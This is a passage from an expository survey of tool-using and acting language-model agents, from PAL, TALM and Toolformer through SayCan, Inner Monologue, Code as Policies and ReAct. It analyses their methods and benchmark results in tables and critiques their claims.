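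The simplest way to hand off arithmetic is to keep the model's written reasoning and add a calculator. When Chen and colleagues used one to correct the equations in Codex's chains of thought, its score on GSM8K rose from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% when it wrote programs instead. They attributed the shortfall to the rigid way the calculator was applied after the reasoning was written, which missed many of the calculations.

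Gao and colleagues also tested the programs without the interpreter, so the model had to write its code and then state the result itself. Its score fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, which they took as evidence that the interpreter was the main source of the gain. This probably overstates the interpreter's contribution. The programs name each intermediate quantity but don't give its value, so the model had to do the whole calculation in one step, much as it does when prompted for the answer alone. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model state each value along the way, scored 65.6% without an interpreter.

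The way the programs were written also affected the score. When Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with single letters in the prompt's examples, the score on GSM8K dropped from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain of thought. Adding comments to explain the letters raised it to 69.0%. Comments and the choice of variable names don't affect what an interpreter computes, so the meaningful names must have helped the model write the right program. Writing each solution as a single expression lowered the score to 47.8%.

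The model also had to be good at code for PAL to beat chain of thought. With text-davinci-001, an earlier OpenAI model, PAL solved 8.6% of the problems and chain of thought solved 26.5%. With its successor, text-davinci-002, PAL solved 65.8% and chain of thought 46.9%.

### TALM and Toolformer

PAL used prompts to specify which tool the model should use and how. Other researchers fine-tuned models to call tools and looked for ways to do so without the thousands of human demonstrations that WebGPT had needed.

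In *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) started from the fact that there are few examples of tool use but many questions with known answers. Working at Google, they used T5 language models with 220 million to 3 billion weights. Asked about today's temperature in New York, for instance, the model would write a weather query, receive the forecast and then state the high.

Training went in rounds:

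1. Fine-tune the model on a small set of examples of tool use.
2. Have the model attempt each training question up to 600 times, with varied calls to the tool.
3. Keep the attempts that end in the known answer, and add them to the set.
4. Fine-tune again on the larger set.

Parisi and colleagues called this self-play, though the model has no opponent and only interacts with a tool. They noted that it amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which only right answers earn a reward. Results improved considerably after one round and kept improving through the third.

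On Natural Questions, TALM began with 150 demonstrations. After two rounds, the smallest model with search beat the largest model without it. The search was unusually easy because the index contained only passages the dataset's makers had marked as containing answers. TALM also beat the plain models on MathQA, a set of word problems, where it wrote a formula and a solver computed the result. When asked how long a car takes to cover 2,450 miles at 535 miles per hour, TALM answered 4.58 hours and a plain model answered 8.5.

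This kind of training needs an answer key, and it keeps any call that leads to the right answer, even by accident. Toolformer, from Meta, did without the key. Schick and colleagues gave GPT-J a few examples of each tool and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. The scaffold ran the calls, and a filter kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict:

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

Here L is the model's loss, which is high when it gives a low probability to the words that actually follow. The loss covers only the next five tokens and gives the nearest one the most weight. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the losses when it sees no call and when it sees the call without the result. A call is kept only if L⁻ − L⁺ is at least τ, a threshold that Schick and colleagues set separately for each tool. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text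 with the kept calls included.

In a sentence about the length of the Nile, for example, a call to the question-answering system returned 6,853 km just before the text gave the same figure, and the call scored 2.08. In a medical text that mentioned "85 patients (23%)", the model inserted a pointless division of 85 by 23, which scored −0.02. But the filter was rough. A search for "Fast train success" returned irrelevant facts about a pop song and still scored 0.92, more than a useful translation at 0.70. The filter was also wasteful, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

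Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer with tool calls on and off, which separates the effect of the training from that of the tools. The table shows the percentage solved in each of three sets of maths problems, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on the same text without calls | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
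| Toolformer, calls switched off | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Training on examples of calculations alone helped a little, but most of the gain came from using the calculator. With it, a model with 6.7 billion weights scored well above GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. These scores are low by the standards of the time because the models saw no examples in their prompts and didn't write out their reasoning. For comparison, Codex with PAL solved 79.4% of SVAMP.

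Toolformer could make only one call per input. Schick and colleagues generated the training calls for each tool separately, so no training example passed one tool's output to another. The model also called a tool for only 8.5% of one set of web questions until the scaffold began to trigger a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens.

Developers have since made tool use a routine part of training, and some no longer use human examples. In *Tool-R0* (2026), one agent invents tasks and another solves them by calling tools, and both improve through reinforcement learning. This is fuller self-play than TALM's, and it starts without demonstrations or existing tasks.

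### Correct calculations, wrong answers

In one GSM8K problem, Bob splits $27,000 equally between three schools to buy books at $500 per 100, so each school gets 1,800 books. A fine-tuned model with 6 billion weights divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54, divided that by 3, and answered 18. The calculator did both divisions correctly, but the model treated 54, the number of batches of 100 books, as the number of books. Cobbe and colleagues also had their largest model write 100 solutions, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the one it rated highest. That solution multiplied 54 by 3 and gave 162, which is also wrong.

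An interpreter has the same limitation, because it will run a program with mistakes in it and return a result that looks just as exact. Chen and colleagues reviewed 198 questions about financial tables and text that Program of Thoughts had apparently got wrong, and none of their error categories was a mistake in calculation. The program used the wrong values from the document in 47% of cases, had the wrong logic in 33%, and had both problems in 15%. The remaining 5% were actually right.

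Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey, offer a way to think about such failures. If eₜ is how far a solution has strayed from the correct one at step t, then roughly

eₜ₊₁ = Jₜeₜ + εₜ,

where εₜ is the new error made at that step and Jₜ is how much the step enlarges or shrinks the error already there. They present this as an aid to analysis, not as something anyone has measured. A calculator removes one source of new error. It does nothing about a question misread at the start, and the survey describes a recurring pattern in which later steps are consistent with an early mistake and reinforce it.

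Cai and colleagues point out that extra sampling reduces random variation but can leave a shared, systematic error unchanged. If most of PAL's 40 programs misread a problem in the same way, the vote selects an answer based on that misreading. An interpreter reports an error when a program crashes, but it cannot detect a program that runs normally and answers a different question.

Running a model's code, unlike using a calculator, can also harm the computer. Chen and colleagues noted that a generated program could contain commands that delete folders. They stopped the programs from importing modules outside an approved set, which worked well enough for maths problems, but they expected such a crude restriction to interfere with other tasks.

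## Choosing actions a robot can carry out

A Python interpreter will run any valid program, but a robot can make only the movements its builders have given it. At any moment many of those are impossible, such as picking up a sponge that is in another room. A language model working from text alone has no information about either limit. In 2022 researchers at Google and elsewhere looked for ways to get a frozen model to produce plans that a robot could follow.

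### Household plans that would not run

Huang and colleagues measured how many of a model's plans a character could carry out in VirtualHome, a simulated household. The character can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking, opening and grabbing, which combine with the objects in the home to give 47,522 permitted steps. GPT-3 wrote plans for 88 everyday tasks, each from a prompt with one worked example. Ten people judged whether the steps would complete the task, and the simulator tested whether the character could carry them out.

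On average, the judges rated 78% of the largest model's plans correct, but only 8% ran in the VirtualHome simulator. Plans written by people scored 70% for correctness, though people had to work within the simulator's limited set of actions. Some of the model's plans used words the simulator did not recognise, as in "microwave the chocolate milk". Others left out a step that a person would take for granted, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Smaller models often produced a higher share of plans that ran. Plans from a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights ran 39% of the time, mostly because the model ignored the task and repeated the steps of the example.

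The remedy was to replace each step with a permitted one. The planner wrote several candidate phrases for the next step, and a second frozen model turned each phrase and each permitted action into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The scaffold then scored every permitted action a:

score(a) = max over â of [similarity(â, a) + β · P(â)].

Here â is a phrase from the planner, P(â) is the average log probability the planner assigned to the phrase's tokens, and β is the weight given to P(â). The scaffold added the highest-scoring action to the prompt in place of the planner's own words, so that the next step followed from something the character could do. It also chose a worked example that resembled the new task.

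With these changes, 73% of the plans ran. The share fell to 36% without the matching, to 40% when the scaffold matched steps only after the model had written the whole plan, and to 61% with a fixed example. But the judges now rated only 66% of the plans correct. The matching handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, and some plans ended too soon because no permitted action was close enough.

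The planner also received no information about the home, so it would write the same plan for fetching a glass of milk whether or not there was any milk.

### SayCan's rule

In SayCan, published in April 2022, Ahn and colleagues had the language model assign a probability to each skill on a fixed list, based on a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The list prevented the model from choosing actions the robot could never perform, such as using a vacuum cleaner, but not from choosing to pick up a sponge that was in another room. Each skill therefore also had an affordance function, which estimated how likely the robot was to succeed in its current situation.

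A short derivation gives the rule for combining the two numbers. A skill either succeeds or fails, so the chance that it advances the task is

P(progress) = P(progress | success) · P(success) + P(progress | failure) · P(failure).

Ahn and colleagues assumed that a failed skill makes no progress, so everything after the plus sign is zero. They also assumed that a successful skill makes progress with the probability that the model gives to its description. With i for the instruction, s for the situation and ℓ for the description, this leaves

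score(ℓ) = p(ℓ | i) · p(success | s, ℓ).

Both assumptions are simplifications. A robot that fails to grasp a glass may knock it over, which is worse than making no progress. The model also assigns a probability to a specific string of words, so the result depends on phrasing as well as meaning. Ahn and colleagues found that misspelling a skill's description, or writing "a" in place of "an", could distort the scores.

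The affordance functions came from reinforcement learning, where a value function predicts how much reward a robot will collect from a given situation. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is the probability of success. In the main tests, however, only picking things up used a learned value function, and the scaffold rescaled its output, treating values of 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. Affordances for going somewhere depended on distance. Putting something down always counted as possible, on the assumption that the model would suggest it only after a pick-up. "Done" had a fixed value of 0.1.

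The prompt began with 17 worked examples, followed by the user's instruction. At each step, the robot carried out the skill with the highest score. The scaffold then added that skill's description to the prompt and scored the skills again, until the choice was "done".

Suppose someone spills a drink and asks for help, and no sponge is in view. The numbers below are invented, except the affordance of "done".

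| Skill | Model's probability | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Find a coke can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Guided by the model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge it cannot see. With the affordances included, it looks for one first. Once it has found the sponge, the affordance of picking it up might rise to 0.85 and the model's probability to 0.60, for a product of 0.51. The robot picks up the sponge and brings it to the user. If the model then gives "done" a probability of 0.80 and "put down the sponge" 0.05, the products are 0.08 and 0.05, and the task ends. Because "done" has an affordance of only 0.1, it outscores a skill that is certain to succeed only if the model gives it more than ten times the probability.

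### Tests in an office kitchen

The robot had wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper, and it worked with 15 objects and five locations. To train its skills, operators used virtual-reality controllers to record 68,000 demonstrations on ten robots over 11 months.

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions, ranging from "How would you let go of the coke can" to requests that took ten or more steps. Some came from crowdworkers and from people in the office. In one of the longer tests, a person who had just worked out asked for a drink and a snack to recover, and the robot brought water and an apple. The tests took place in a real office kitchen and in a mock one, where the robot had learned its skills. Three people judged whether each plan would achieve the instruction, and three judged whether the robot achieved it. A success counted only if at least two of the three agreed.

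With PaLM as the planner, 84% of the plans in the mock kitchen were right and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning was almost as accurate in the real kitchen, but the robot failed to carry out about one in four correct plans there, compared with about one in eight in the mock kitchen. In a separate test with drawers, every plan was right, but the robot succeeded only 33% of the time, mainly because it did not open the drawer wide enough or close it completely.

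Without the language model, the robot failed at most tasks. When Ahn and colleagues gave the instruction directly to the network that controlled the skills, the robot completed none of the tasks. When they instead matched the instruction to the closest command from the robot's training, it completed 9%, all of which needed only one skill.

### How much the affordances added

Ahn and colleagues also tested two setups without the affordance functions. In one, the scaffold chose the skill that the language model gave the highest probability. In the other, the model wrote its plan freely and the scaffold matched each step to the nearest skill, much as Huang and colleagues had. The first version of the SayCan paper used FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights, and a revision later in 2022 used PaLM. The table shows the percentage of correct plans in the mock kitchen.

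| Planner | FLAN | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities and affordances | 70 | 84 |
| Model's probabilities alone | 38 | 67 |
| Free text matched to skills | 43 | 74 |

The paper's introduction states that grounding the model with affordances "nearly doubles the performance". This is fair for FLAN, where the rate rose from 38% to 70%. With PaLM, the rate rose by only a quarter over the model's probabilities alone, and by about an eighth over free text. It would be more accurate to say that affordances halved PaLM's share of wrong plans, from 33% to 16%. Ahn and colleagues did not report how often the robot succeeded with plans made without affordances, so the table doesn't show how much affordances improved the robot's actual performance.

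The better model depended less on the scaffold. Size does not fully explain the difference, since a PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored 72% with free text, far higher than the larger FLAN did. The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion weights, scored 38%.

Affordances mattered most when the right plan depended on where the robot was and what it was holding. Eleven of the instructions tested this, for example by asking the robot to put a can on the far counter when it was already holding the can. FLAN planned 64% of these correctly with affordances, 18% from its probabilities alone and none with free text. Even PaLM planned only 36% correctly with free text.

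### Early stopping and negation

Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance functions. They gave the same split in both versions of the paper, although the first had about 30 wrong plans and the revision about 16, so they may not have recounted. In the revision, that split would mean about ten errors from the language model and six from the affordance functions.

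On long tasks, the model's usual mistake was to stop early, for instance after bringing one of two objects, even though "done" had a low affordance. The model had learned when to stop from the examples in the prompt. In a text-only simulation of 50 instructions, a model with no examples got about half the plans right, but only 10% if it also had to finish with "done". One example raised that to 64%, and the full set of 17 raised it to 88%.

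The planner also struggled with negation, as in a request for something from the table that isn't an apple, and with vague descriptions such as "a drink with caffeine". Affordances cannot correct such errors, because the robot can pick up an apple. In an appendix, Ahn and colleagues tried a prompt that had the model write a short explanation before each plan. One of the prompt's worked examples was a request for something other than fruit.

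SayCan also could not easily recover when a skill failed. The scaffold added the skill's description to the prompt whether or not the robot had succeeded. If the gripper missed a can, the prompt still listed "pick up the coke can" as a completed step, and the most likely next step was to take the can somewhere. The affordance score for putting something down was always 1, so SayCan could not use it to detect an empty gripper.

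### Reporting results to the planner

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, another paper from Google, addressed this by putting the results of each action into the prompt as text. The scaffold could report whether the last skill had succeeded, which objects were in view or which parts of the task were complete. The planner could also ask a person a question. The language models stayed frozen and learned from a few examples in the prompt how to use these reports. (Yao and colleagues later compared ReAct with this method.)

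The kitchen experiments compared SayCan with two versions that had feedback, over 120 runs in total. In some runs, a person deliberately interfered to make a skill fail. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the task.

| Task | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50.0 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Handling objects and driving | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
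| Drawers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Handling objects, with interference | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Handling objects and driving, with interference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| All runs | 30.8 | 48.7 | 60.4 |

The robot could have obtained the 18-point gain on its own, because a trained image classifier produced the success reports. The further 12 points came from object lists that a person supplied, so they indicate what very good object recognition might add. The interference inflates the overall difference, but feedback also helped in most of the undisturbed tasks.

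A smaller experiment used automatic feedback throughout. Huang, Xia and colleagues had a robot arm stack blocks and sort objects on a table, and added random errors to its movements. When the planner received only one list of objects at the start, a setup similar to the robot demonstration in *Socratic Models*, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. The success rate was 45% with updated lists alone, 40% with success reports alone, and 90% with both. A plan based on one list leaves out any object hidden at the start, and a planner without success reports does not retry a failed grasp. Each figure covers only 20 runs.

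Some of the planner's responses went beyond the examples in its prompt. In one test, the robot had to put two blocks in a bowl, but it failed to lift a purple one that the researchers had made too heavy. When told about the weight, the model proposed finding a lighter block. When a person wrote "please stop", it chose "done". The model was inconsistent, however, and sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed using objects that were not there. The feedback could also be wrong. If the classifier missed a success, the robot repeated a finished step, and if it reported a false success, the planner continued as though the step had succeeded.

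### Programs that control the robot

SayCan and Inner Monologue could only combine skills the robot already had. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead had a frozen Codex model write a Python program to control the robot. The prompt showed the model functions for finding objects and moving the robot, and examples of instructions followed by code. Two months later, PAL also had Codex write Python programs, but to solve word problems.

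One of their examples is an instruction to move a can slightly to the right. A planner like SayCan's can do this only if someone has already trained a skill for it. Codex wrote a program that grasps the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves there and lets go. A program can also keep checking the camera as it runs. In the same style, an invented instruction to push a mug left until it is near a plate could become:

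```
while distance("mug", "plate") > 0.12:
    push("mug", dx=-0.02)
```

The loop measures the distance after every push without calling the language model again. In SayCan, by contrast, the model cannot influence a skill once the skill has started. Codex also had to choose numbers for vague words. When asked to repeat a movement "but faster", it doubled the speed.

If the program called a function that did not exist, the scaffold prompted the model to write it, then to write any missing functions that the new one called. With this method, Codex also solved 39.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, a record at the time.

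*Code as Policies* gave the model more freedom than SayCan, but it had no step like SayCan's estimate of the chance of success before every skill. Its scaffold rejected programs that imported other code or called certain risky Python functions. These restrictions help protect the computer, but keeping the arm from hitting a cupboard depends on the robot functions and any checks the model happens to write.

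### Planners and action models in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems still separate planning from control, but they replace the fixed list of skills with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language directly into movements. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a reasoning model plans the task and directs an action model. To sort rubbish, for example, the reasoning model would look up the local recycling rules online before the robot moved anything. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a successor to the reasoning model that also leaves the movements to a separate action model.

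*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes systems that pair a planner with an action model as a single loop. The planner issues an instruction, and the action model follows it until a success detector or a timer ends the step. The planner runs much less often than the action model because each call takes a lot of computation. Unlike SayCan's planner, it also receives images, and some developers also fine-tune it for planning. Other designs use one model for both planning and action. According to *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot model π0.5 first predicts the next subtask in words and then generates the movements for it.

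SayCan's robot always attempted the skill that the scaffold selected. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that an action model may not follow its plan so closely. The model usually receives the images and the original instruction as well as the plan, so it can learn to choose its movements from the first two and ignore the plan.

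## Alternating written reasoning with actions

The planners in SayCan and Inner Monologue wrote little besides the next step. A person doing the same chores would also think about what is left to do, or where a sponge is likely to be. Chain-of-thought prompting got language models to write out their reasoning, but the models could draw facts only from their weights. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues combined written reasoning with actions in ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting").

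### Thoughts as actions

In the basic loop, the model reads the context cₜ and goes straight to the next command, aₜ. Yao and colleagues pointed out that this can be a large step, because the right command may depend on several earlier observations at once. They therefore enlarged the action space, A, to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the set of all possible texts. After a command from A, the context grows by the command and its observation, as before:

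cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

When the model emits free text from L, called a thought, nothing happens in the environment and no observation comes back. The context gains only the thought:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

A thought can affect the outcome because it becomes part of the model's input for later commands. In a thought, the model might divide a goal into parts, pick out a fact from a long observation, supply common knowledge, or change the plan after a command fails.

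An agent that learned from scratch would rarely produce useful text, because the possible texts are endless. PaLM had learned from pretraining what sensible text looks like. Yao and colleagues kept the 540-billion-parameter version frozen and showed it a few tasks that people had solved, with their thoughts written alongside their commands. In the question-answering examples, thoughts and commands alternated. For games and shopping, where a task could take dozens of commands, the examples included thoughts only at important points, and the model decided when to write one.

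### One question, step by step

HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The scaffold accepted three commands:

- `search[name]` returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar titles if there was no such page.
- `lookup[text]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the text, like the find function in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` ended the task.

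Much better search tools existed, but Yao and colleagues wanted the model to have to reason about what to look for.

One of the six examples in the prompt asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. A person wrote the thoughts and commands, which are shortened here, and the observations came from Wikipedia.

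| Step | Thought | Command | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area, then its elevation | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | Mountain building in Colorado and nearby |
| 2 | No mention of the eastern sector, so look it up | `lookup[eastern sector]` | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | `search[High Plains]` | The name refers to two different regions |
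| 4 | The one in the United States is needed | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | They rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | That is the answer | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

The question never mentions the High Plains, so a single search for the whole question might miss them.

Yao and colleagues made their comparison prompts by deleting parts of these records. Removing the thoughts left a prompt for acting alone, removing the commands and observations left a chain-of-thought prompt, and removing everything but the question and answer left a standard prompt.

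### HotpotQA and FEVER

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from frozen PaLM on HotpotQA and FEVER. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
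| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then voting | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Voting first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best supervised system of the time | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct with Wikipedia did slightly worse than a standard prompt with neither reasoning nor tools. It did better than the standard prompt on FEVER, where a small detail can decide the answer. One FEVER claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With ReAct, the model looked up the film, found that it came out in 2007 and rejected the claim. With chain of thought, it asserted that the date was right.

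The best results came from combining ReAct with voting, and the scaffold controlled when to switch between them. One version started with ReAct and switched to voting if there was no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The other started with voting and switched to ReAct if the most common answer made up less than half of the sampled answers. These combinations beat voting alone by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER, but they still scored far below the supervised systems.

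Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the errors with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. They also appeared behind 14% of the correct answers with chain of thought and 6% of those with ReAct. One question asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first. The model found a page about a district of Venice, found nothing for About Time, wrote that it was a 2013 film, and answered San Marco, which happened to be right.

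Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's wrong answers, compared with 16% for chain of thought. They included loops, in which the model repeated the same thoughts and commands until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues suspected that the loops occurred because the model always emitted the most probable next token. Unhelpful search results caused another 23% of the wrong answers, and the model often failed to recover from them. In the remaining 29%, the answer was right but did not exactly match the answer key, about the same share as with chain of thought.

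### Smaller models and fine-tuning

With PaLM models of 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, ReAct performed worst of the four basic prompting methods on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning both how to reason and how to act from a handful of examples.

For each method, Yao and colleagues then collected 3,000 runs that had ended in the right answer and fine-tuned the smaller models to reproduce them. This changed the ranking, making ReAct the best of the four methods. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

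The ReAct paper argued that training on questions and answers, with or without reasoning, mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them invented. Training on runs that include commands teaches it how to find facts, which also helps with new questions. As training continued, models trained without commands soon got worse, while those trained with commands generally kept improving.

Yao and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning in the fine-tuning and only suggested it for future work. However, *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) lists reinforcement learning as ReAct's method for controlling its steps.

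### Self-ask

Self-ask, also published in October 2022 by Press and colleagues, handles questions with several parts more simply than ReAct. It addresses the compositionality gap, their term for how often a model can answer each part of a question but not the whole. In an example from Mialon and colleagues, a model correctly gives the dates of a celebrity's birth and death but gets the age at death wrong. Larger GPT-3 models were better at answering both the parts and the whole, but the gap did not shrink. Each example in a self-ask prompt has labeled follow-up questions with their answers, then a final answer marked with a fixed phrase. A scaffold can use these labels to find each follow-up question, send it to a search engine, and insert the result. These questions are self-ask's only command, whereas ReAct can use any set of commands. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language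 Models, a Survey*, self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than chain of thought on three sets of multi-part questions.

### A simulated house and a simulated shop

ALFWorld is a text-based game set in a house. The player types commands such as `go to cabinet 1` to complete one of six types of task, such as heating food or examining an object under a lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations and take more than 50 steps.

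Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games for each type of task and put two of them in each prompt, which gave six possible prompts per type, counting order. They tested on 134 new games. The table gives the percentage solved by frozen PaLM with the best of the six prompts, and by BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert games for each type of task. The third column shows results for a variant of ReAct modelled on Inner Monologue.

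| Task | Acting alone | ReAct | Inner Monologue style | BUTLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 88 | 92 | 62 | 46 |
| Clean it first | 42 | 58 | 68 | 39 |
| Heat it first | 74 | 96 | 87 | 74 |
| Cool it first | 67 | 86 | 57 | 100 |
| Examine it under a lamp | 72 | 78 | 39 | 22 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 41 | 41 | 33 | 24 |
| All games | 45 | 71 | 53 | 37 |

In one game, the player had to put a clean knife on a countertop. Without written reasoning, the model found a knife but tried to clean it without going to the sink. The attempt had no effect, and the model repeated the same round of commands until the end of the game. With ReAct, the model first wrote that it had to find a knife, clean it and put it down. After picking up the knife, it wrote that it should go to the sink next, and it went there.

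ReAct solved an average of 57% of games over the six prompts, and even its worst result, 48%, beat the best result for acting alone. With the same pair of examples, adding thoughts raised the number of solved games by 33% to 90%. The average increase was 62%, which implies that acting alone solved roughly 35% of games on average.

The gap between the best results, 71% for ReAct and 45% for acting alone, is harder to interpret. Acting alone averages 64% across the six types of task, far more than its 45% for all games, so the figures for each type presumably come from whichever prompt worked best for that type. ReAct averages 75% across the types. Each type has its own prompts, so the best ones could be chosen for each type separately. Thoughts would then add about 11 points rather than 26. Acting alone seems to have depended more than ReAct on having the right examples.

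Yao and colleagues noted that other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on 3,553 games and far surpassed BUTLER. They left that system out of their comparison because it had trained on all six types of task together.

WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model must find and buy something that fits an instruction. With one worked example, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tests, compared with 30.1% for acting without written reasoning. An agent trained to imitate 1,012 human shopping sessions succeeded in 29.1%. Human experts reached 59.6%, partly because they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

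One task was to buy a pack of sixteen apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. When the model acted without writing its reasoning, it clicked on the first result, a strawberry banana snack at $85, and bought it. With ReAct, it wrote that this product had the wrong flavour, opened another one and chose the right flavour and size. But just before choosing, it had written that the pack of six was suitable, and it then clicked on the pack of sixteen. The written reasoning was evidently not a full account of how it chose. Mialon and colleagues wrote in their survey that how far models use the steps they write "remains poorly understood".

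A single example suggests that thoughts influence the model's actions. In an ALFWorld game that ReAct had failed, a person deleted an invented sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then solved the game. However, the hints also gave the model new information.

### What the thoughts contained

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. The examples in the Inner Monologue style contained more thoughts, but these only broke down the current goal and stated the current subgoal. They included no reasoning about when a subgoal was complete, what should come next or where an object was likely to be.

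With these prompts, the best result was 53% and the average was 48%, compared with 71% and 57% for ReAct. In the game with the knife, the model kept writing that it needed to find a clean knife. It then picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop, and kept trying to put it down again. The full ReAct thoughts were worse on only one type of task, cleaning. However, the experiment compared two styles of prompt in a text game and did not test the robot system itself.

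### Challenges from Arizona State University

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), at Arizona State University, argued in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that ReAct's thoughts had little to do with its success. They changed ReAct's ALFWorld examples in a dozen ways and tested them on newer models, using 134 games for the two GPT-3.5 models and, to save money, 60 for GPT-4 and Claude Opus. The table shows the percentage of games solved.

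| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| The same, without names of objects and places | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Sentences within each thought reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
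| Two failed commands added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands added and explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Different destination and pointless repetition | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| One example of every type of task | 32.0 | Too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
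| One of the two from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that alternating thoughts with commands is unnecessary, because the OpenAI models did much better with all the thoughts at the start. They also concluded that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, because a stock phrase about taking a deep breath often worked as well. Their third conclusion was that performance depends on how closely the examples match the task, which suggests that the models imitate the examples rather than reason.

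The first conclusion holds for these models in this game. But the result is not evidence against written reasoning, because a prompt with all its thoughts at the start still has the model write out a plan before it acts. The result also depends on the game. Nothing in an ALFWorld house moves unless the player moves it, so a general plan made at the start stays valid. In question answering, which Verma and colleagues did not test, a full plan is not always possible at the start. Someone answering the question about the Colorado orogeny, for example, cannot plan a search for the High Plains before learning that they are involved.

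The evidence for the second conclusion is mixed. Claude Opus did best with the original prompt, solving 34 of 60 games, but solved only 18 with the stock phrase. The changes for the other three models were smaller and went in both directions. With only 60 games, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so many of the differences for GPT-4 and Claude could be due to chance.

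The third conclusion has the best support. When both examples came from another type of task, no model solved more than 6.6% of the games. This may be partly because the models had to guess how to write some commands. For heating tasks, for instance, the examples showed only how to put an object somewhere, and the basic prompt didn't list the commands. But unfamiliar commands cannot explain why GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do so with two, which needs no new command.

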